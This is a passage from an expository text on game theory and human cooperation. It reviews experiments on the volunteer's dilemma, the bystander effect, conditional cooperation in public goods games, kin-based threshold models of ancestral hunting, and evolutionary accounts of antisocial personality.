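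People also differed more than the simplest noisy-choice model predicts. If everyone in groups of six volunteered with probability 31 percent, nearly all of them would volunteer between 2 and 10 times in 20 rounds. Individual rates varied more widely than that, so Goeree and colleagues also fitted a version in which some people get more satisfaction from volunteering than others. In that version, few people are indifferent between the two options, and most either usually volunteer or usually do not, depending on how much they enjoy it, much as some grackles steal more than others. The population's average can then settle near a mixed equilibrium without anyone following a mixed strategy.

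### Other causes of a group-size effect

Mixed equilibria are not the only possible reason that people volunteer less in larger groups. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) studied prisoner's dilemmas with different numbers of players and kept the main payoffs constant as groups grew. Cooperation fell there too, which they attribute to greater uncertainty about what the others will do. Since many explanations predict a fall, an experimenter has to compare its size with the size predicted by the mixed equilibrium.

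Group size does not always affect volunteering. In *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025) hired more than 2,000 people through an online labour market to rate comments for hate speech. After the first batch, workers could volunteer to rate a second. If at least one member of a team volunteered, every member received a bonus of 0.90 euros. Between 51 and 55 percent volunteered, whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members, so a team of 300 had about 160 volunteers when one was enough to earn the bonus.

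These workers did respond to money. Among people who worked for themselves alone, 68 percent accepted a second batch for 0.90 euros and 27 percent accepted it for no pay. Workers in teams of 300 also underestimated the chance that a teammate would volunteer, putting it at 71 percent on average when it was practically 100. A worker with that belief would expect to gain about 0.26 euros by volunteering. If willingness rises in proportion to pay, about 39 percent would have volunteered, so mistaken beliefs explain only part of the excess.

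The other results are harder to reconcile with a mixed equilibrium. Workers were more willing to volunteer when they thought someone else was likely to, although the best reply in that case is not to volunteer. Hillenbrand and colleagues suggest that people who expect others to help do not want to seem selfish. In a further experiment, they told workers that the second batch served no purpose beyond the bonus, and volunteering did depend on team size. The volunteer's dilemma may predict behaviour best when money is the only reason to volunteer.

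### Unequal costs

In most real groups, helping is a greater burden for some members than for others. At a mixed equilibrium, each player must be indifferent between volunteering and holding back. That indifference depends on how often the other player volunteers, so, unexpectedly, each player's predicted rate of volunteering depends on the other's burden.

Diekmann tested the mixed equilibrium with pairs in which volunteering cost one player 20 and the other 80, for a benefit of 100 each. At this equilibrium, each player volunteers just often enough to leave the other indifferent between volunteering and not, so the low-cost player volunteers 20 percent of the time and the high-cost player 80 percent. By the same logic, bystanders who cannot swim would be the most likely to jump in to save someone who is drowning.

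The students did the reverse. Of those with the low cost, 84 percent volunteered, compared with 7 percent of those with the high cost. A pair with one player of each type would succeed about 85 percent of the time, almost the same as at the mixed equilibrium, but would spend an average of 22 on volunteering instead of 68.

People seem to use the difference in cost as a cue for who should act, just as Bourgeois players use possession of a territory. This is condition-dependent behaviour, and it makes the mixed equilibrium a poor prediction for any group whose members know that one of them can help at a much lower cost. The cue may be weaker in larger groups with small differences in cost. In groups of five where one player's cost was 40 and the others' was 50, only 30 percent of the low-cost players volunteered, compared with 56 percent of the others. The mixed equilibrium also predicts that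 low-cost players volunteer less often, but it predicts much lower rates, 1 percent for them and 20 percent for the others.

Weesie and Franzen analysed another version of the game, in which all volunteers split the cost equally, as the two drivers do in the snowdrift story. The theory predicts more volunteering than when each volunteer bears the full cost, but volunteering still declines as groups get larger.

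### Bystanders

In *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985), Diekmann linked the game to Darley and Latané's finding that people are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. Psychologists call this the bystander effect and usually explain it without game theory. Bystanders may fear embarrassment if no help is needed, take others' inaction as a sign that nothing is wrong, or feel less responsible in a crowd.

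*The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect* (Campos-Mercade, 2020) reports an experiment designed to separate these explanations from free-riding. One participant, the victim, steadily lost money until a bystander paid a fixed amount to stop the loss. Everyone knew exactly how much help the victim needed, so embarrassment and misreading the situation could not affect the results. Most lone bystanders helped immediately. With a second bystander present, most waited several seconds, and with four they waited even longer. The delay suggests that they were hoping somebody else would pay, because a weaker sense of responsibility could explain why people help less often but not why they help later.

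The victims, however, received help sooner and more often when there were more bystanders, contrary to the model's prediction for identical bystanders. About 30 percent of the participants never helped, so a larger group was more likely to include someone willing to help. If everyone else eventually helps, a victim gets no help 30 percent of the time with one bystander, 9 percent with two and less than 1 percent with four.

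One person's chance of helping and the chance that anyone helps can therefore move in opposite directions. If each of N bystanders independently helps with probability p, the victim receives help with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose a lone bystander helps half the time, while each member of a crowd of 16 helps 14 percent of the time. Each person in the crowd is less than a third as likely to help, but the victim's chance of receiving help rises from 50 percent to 91 percent.

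Adding people to a group gives willing helpers a reason to wait, but it also raises the chance that a willing helper is there. Which effect is larger depends on how many people would help if they were alone. In *When are groups less moral than individuals?* (2020), Campos-Mercade used laboratory and field data to show that a group is less likely than one person to produce a morally desirable outcome if most people are moral, and more likely if most are not. *Are Victims Truly Worse Off in the Presence of Bystanders?* describes games about giving money in which fewer individuals gave when others could also give, but recipients ended up better off.

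Philpot and colleagues (2020) studied security-camera recordings of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, England. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten conflicts, and usually several did. The chance that at least one would intervene was higher when more bystanders were present.

The footage contradicts the prediction that larger groups of identical people more often fail to help. It does not contradict the bystander effect, since each person may still have been less likely to act in a crowd. It also does not establish which game the bystanders were playing. Several people stepping in would be wasteful in a volunteer's dilemma, but separating two fighters may take more than one person, and joining someone who has already stepped in may be safer than going first. The recordings do not show what the bystanders stood to lose or whether the same people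 would step in again. Crowded streets may also differ from quiet ones in other ways, such as how violent the conflicts become.

### Types of player and conditional cooperation

A polymorphism in people would require lasting types with equal average payoffs. Kurzban and Houser reported something close to this in 2005. They had 84 people play several linear public goods games in groups of four, with players taking turns to see the group's total contribution and revise their own. They classified 20 percent as free-riders, who contributed little whatever the others did, 13 percent as cooperators, who consistently contributed a lot, and 63 percent as reciprocators, who contributed more when others did. Most people kept to their type in later games, and all three types earned similar amounts. Kurzban and Houser took this as a sign that the types might be in a stable equilibrium.

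Similar earnings are surprising because unconditional cooperators and free-riders have no mixed equilibrium in a linear game. If cooperators did earn as much as free-riders, others must have contributed more in response to them, as reciprocators do. The result therefore fits a snowdrift game less well than it fits a mixture that depends on reciprocity, like those Peña and colleagues found in models of repeated games. However, the evidence for equal earnings is weak, because only 11 of the 84 people were cooperators. The payoffs were also an hour or so of laboratory earnings, which may have little to do with reproductive success.

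Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr measured conditional cooperation more directly in 2001. They put 44 students in groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens. Each token contributed paid 0.4 to every member, so the contributor lost 0.6 whatever the others did. The students listed how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others. About half would contribute more when the others contributed more, and about 30 percent would contribute nothing regardless.

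The largest group of people are neither unconditional cooperators nor free-riders, which challenges the idea that populations consist of these two types. The direction in which people respond to others matters even more. In a snowdrift game, the best reply to more cooperation is to cooperate less, which holds the population at an intermediate share of cooperators. People who match others' contributions don't have this effect. If everyone contributes 80 percent of what the others did in the previous round, contributions fall by about 90 percent in ten rounds. An experimenter who stopped after three rounds would still see contributions at about half their original level and might mistake the decline for a stable mixture.

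### Confusion and learning

Conditional cooperation may not be a real preference. In 2016, Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West had people play a linear public goods game with computers, which cannot benefit from anyone's contribution. Many still contributed more when the computers did, and the mix of apparent player types was much the same as with human partners. Conditional cooperators were also more likely to believe, wrongly, that their most profitable choice depended on what others contributed. In chat logs from other experiments, players often mistake a linear public goods game for a coordination problem, as Kristensen, Ohtsuki and Chisholm point out in *Ancestral social environments plus nonlinear benefits can explain cooperation in human societies* (2022).

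Confusion would also explain why cooperation appears where theory predicts none. If contributing nothing earns the most, players can only err by contributing something, so every mistake counts as cooperation. Contributions should then fall as players learn. In 2021, Burton-Chellew and West found that learning from one's own earnings best explained how quickly contributions declined across 237 public goods games.

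Confusion about the payoffs probably explains only part of why people cooperate. Raihani and Bshary cite evidence that people cooperate more when others can see what they contribute, when they will meet again and when they are dealing with relatives. Confusion alone does not explain why being seen makes a difference.

A snowdrift game against computers would help to separate the explanations. Players who care only about their own earnings still gain by cooperating with a defector in this game, so they should cooperate just as often with computers that cooperate as often as people do. If players cooperated less with the computers, some of their cooperation with people must have come from concern for the partner. Varying the cost of cooperating in the same experiment would show whether players understood their own payoffs.

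### Ancestral groups and nonlinear benefits

Kristensen and colleagues propose a model that connects laboratory behaviour to human evolution. In threshold games, a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors may exist, but cooperators cannot reach it when they are rare. The researchers suggest that early humans overcame this difficulty by working mostly with relatives. Relatives tend to share a strategy, so even a rare cooperator would often have had enough partners for a hunt to succeed. As people began to work with strangers, cooperation could survive because it was already common.

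Two of the paper's examples, both with groups of eight, end differently. In one, a hunt needs five hunters. Success brings everyone 3, and hunting costs each hunter 1 whether or not it succeeds. Hunters and free-riders can then coexist only if a hunter's participation decides the outcome at least a third of the time. Among strangers that chance never exceeds 29 percent, so cooperation eventually disappears as people stop grouping with relatives. In the other example, four hunters are enough and a failed hunt costs each hunter only 0.5 instead of 1. For groups of strangers, these payoffs give a stable mixture with about 47 percent cooperators, which persists as long as their share never falls below about 30 percent.

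The model shows that this history is possible. Archaeological evidence supports one part of it. Early humans moved materials about 13 kilometres before 1.6 million years ago but hundreds of kilometres after 130,000 years ago, which suggests that exchange networks had expanded beyond kin. The returns from hunting also tend to follow an S-shaped curve. But nobody has measured what ancestral hunters gained and lost, and a modest change in those payoffs determines whether cooperation survives. The model also assumes that offspring from all groups compete with each other equally. If relatives live together and compete mainly among themselves, grouping with kin helps cooperators less.

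Kristensen and colleagues cite the different types of player in experiments as further support, but these types do not match the model well. Individuals in the model always cooperate or always defect, whereas the most common type in the laboratory responds to others. The idea that people bring habits from threshold tasks into linear games fits the experiments a little better, because matching others can make sense when a group is close to its threshold. Once the group has enough contributors, though, further contributions are wasted. About 14 percent of the students in Fischbacher's experiment contributed more as others did up to a point and then less, as this idea would predict, but many more kept increasing their contributions.

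The model also requires inherited differences in cooperation. In 2008, Cesarini and colleagues compared identical and fraternal twins in Sweden and the United States who played a trust game, in which one player sends money and the other can return some of it. They estimated that genetic differences explained roughly 10 to 20 percent of the variation in cooperation. Selection could act on these genetic differences, but a mutation–selection balance would explain them as well as a mixed equilibrium would.

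### Antisocial personality

The boldest claim about a human polymorphism is the psychologist Linda Mealey's 1995 proposal that sociopathy, the persistent exploitation of others, has two forms. In her account, people with the primary form are genetically disposed to cheat, and frequency-dependent selection has kept a small number of them in the population because cheating is advantageous as long as cheats are rare. The secondary form is condition-dependent, with people turning to cheating in response to disadvantage.

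Twin studies estimate that genetic differences account for around 40 or 50 percent of the variation in antisocial behaviour. But a mixed equilibrium would also require antisocial people to have more children than others when they are rare and fewer when they are common, and nobody has measured whether they do.

Later genetic research counts against a simple division of people into two types. In 2022, Tielbeek and colleagues combined genetic data from about 85,000 people and found only one region of the genome, in the gene *FOXP2*, with a clear statistical link to antisocial behaviour. The effect of that region was tiny, so the inherited part of the variation seems to come from a very large number of genes with small effects.

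That is hard to reconcile with two lasting types. When a trait depends on many genes, reproduction reshuffles them every generation, so the children of a highly antisocial and a highly cooperative parent tend to fall in between. Frequency-dependent selection would then shift the population's average without maintaining two separate groups. In that case, a small share of very antisocial people needs no more special explanation than a small share of very tall people. Two types could persist if a single gene, or a block of genes inherited together, switched between them. A study of this size should have detected a common variant with so large an effect, though it could have missed rare ones.

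Mutation may explain much of the variation instead. In 2012, Verweij and colleagues analysed four dimensions of ordinary temperament in more than 8,000 people. Common genetic variants together explained only about 7 percent of the differences, less than expected if selection had kept the responsible variants common. People whose parents were distantly related also tended to have less socially desirable traits, as expected if many of the variants were rare and harmful. Verweij and colleagues concluded that the results fit a balance between mutation and selection. The study measured temperament in general, so it provides only indirect evidence about antisocial personality.

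Data on reproduction fit Mealey's account better, but they do not support an equilibrium. Yao and colleagues reported in 2014, using Swedish population registers, that people with criminal convictions had more children on average than people without, mainly because they had children with more partners. So antisocial behaviour does not necessarily reduce reproductive success, at least in a modern welfare state. But a mixed equilibrium requires sociopaths and other people to have equal reproductive success, and most people with a conviction are not sociopaths. Researchers could test whether the advantage shrinks as offenders become more common by comparing regions or generations with different proportions of offenders, provided they could separate the effect of that proportion from the effects of wealth and policing.
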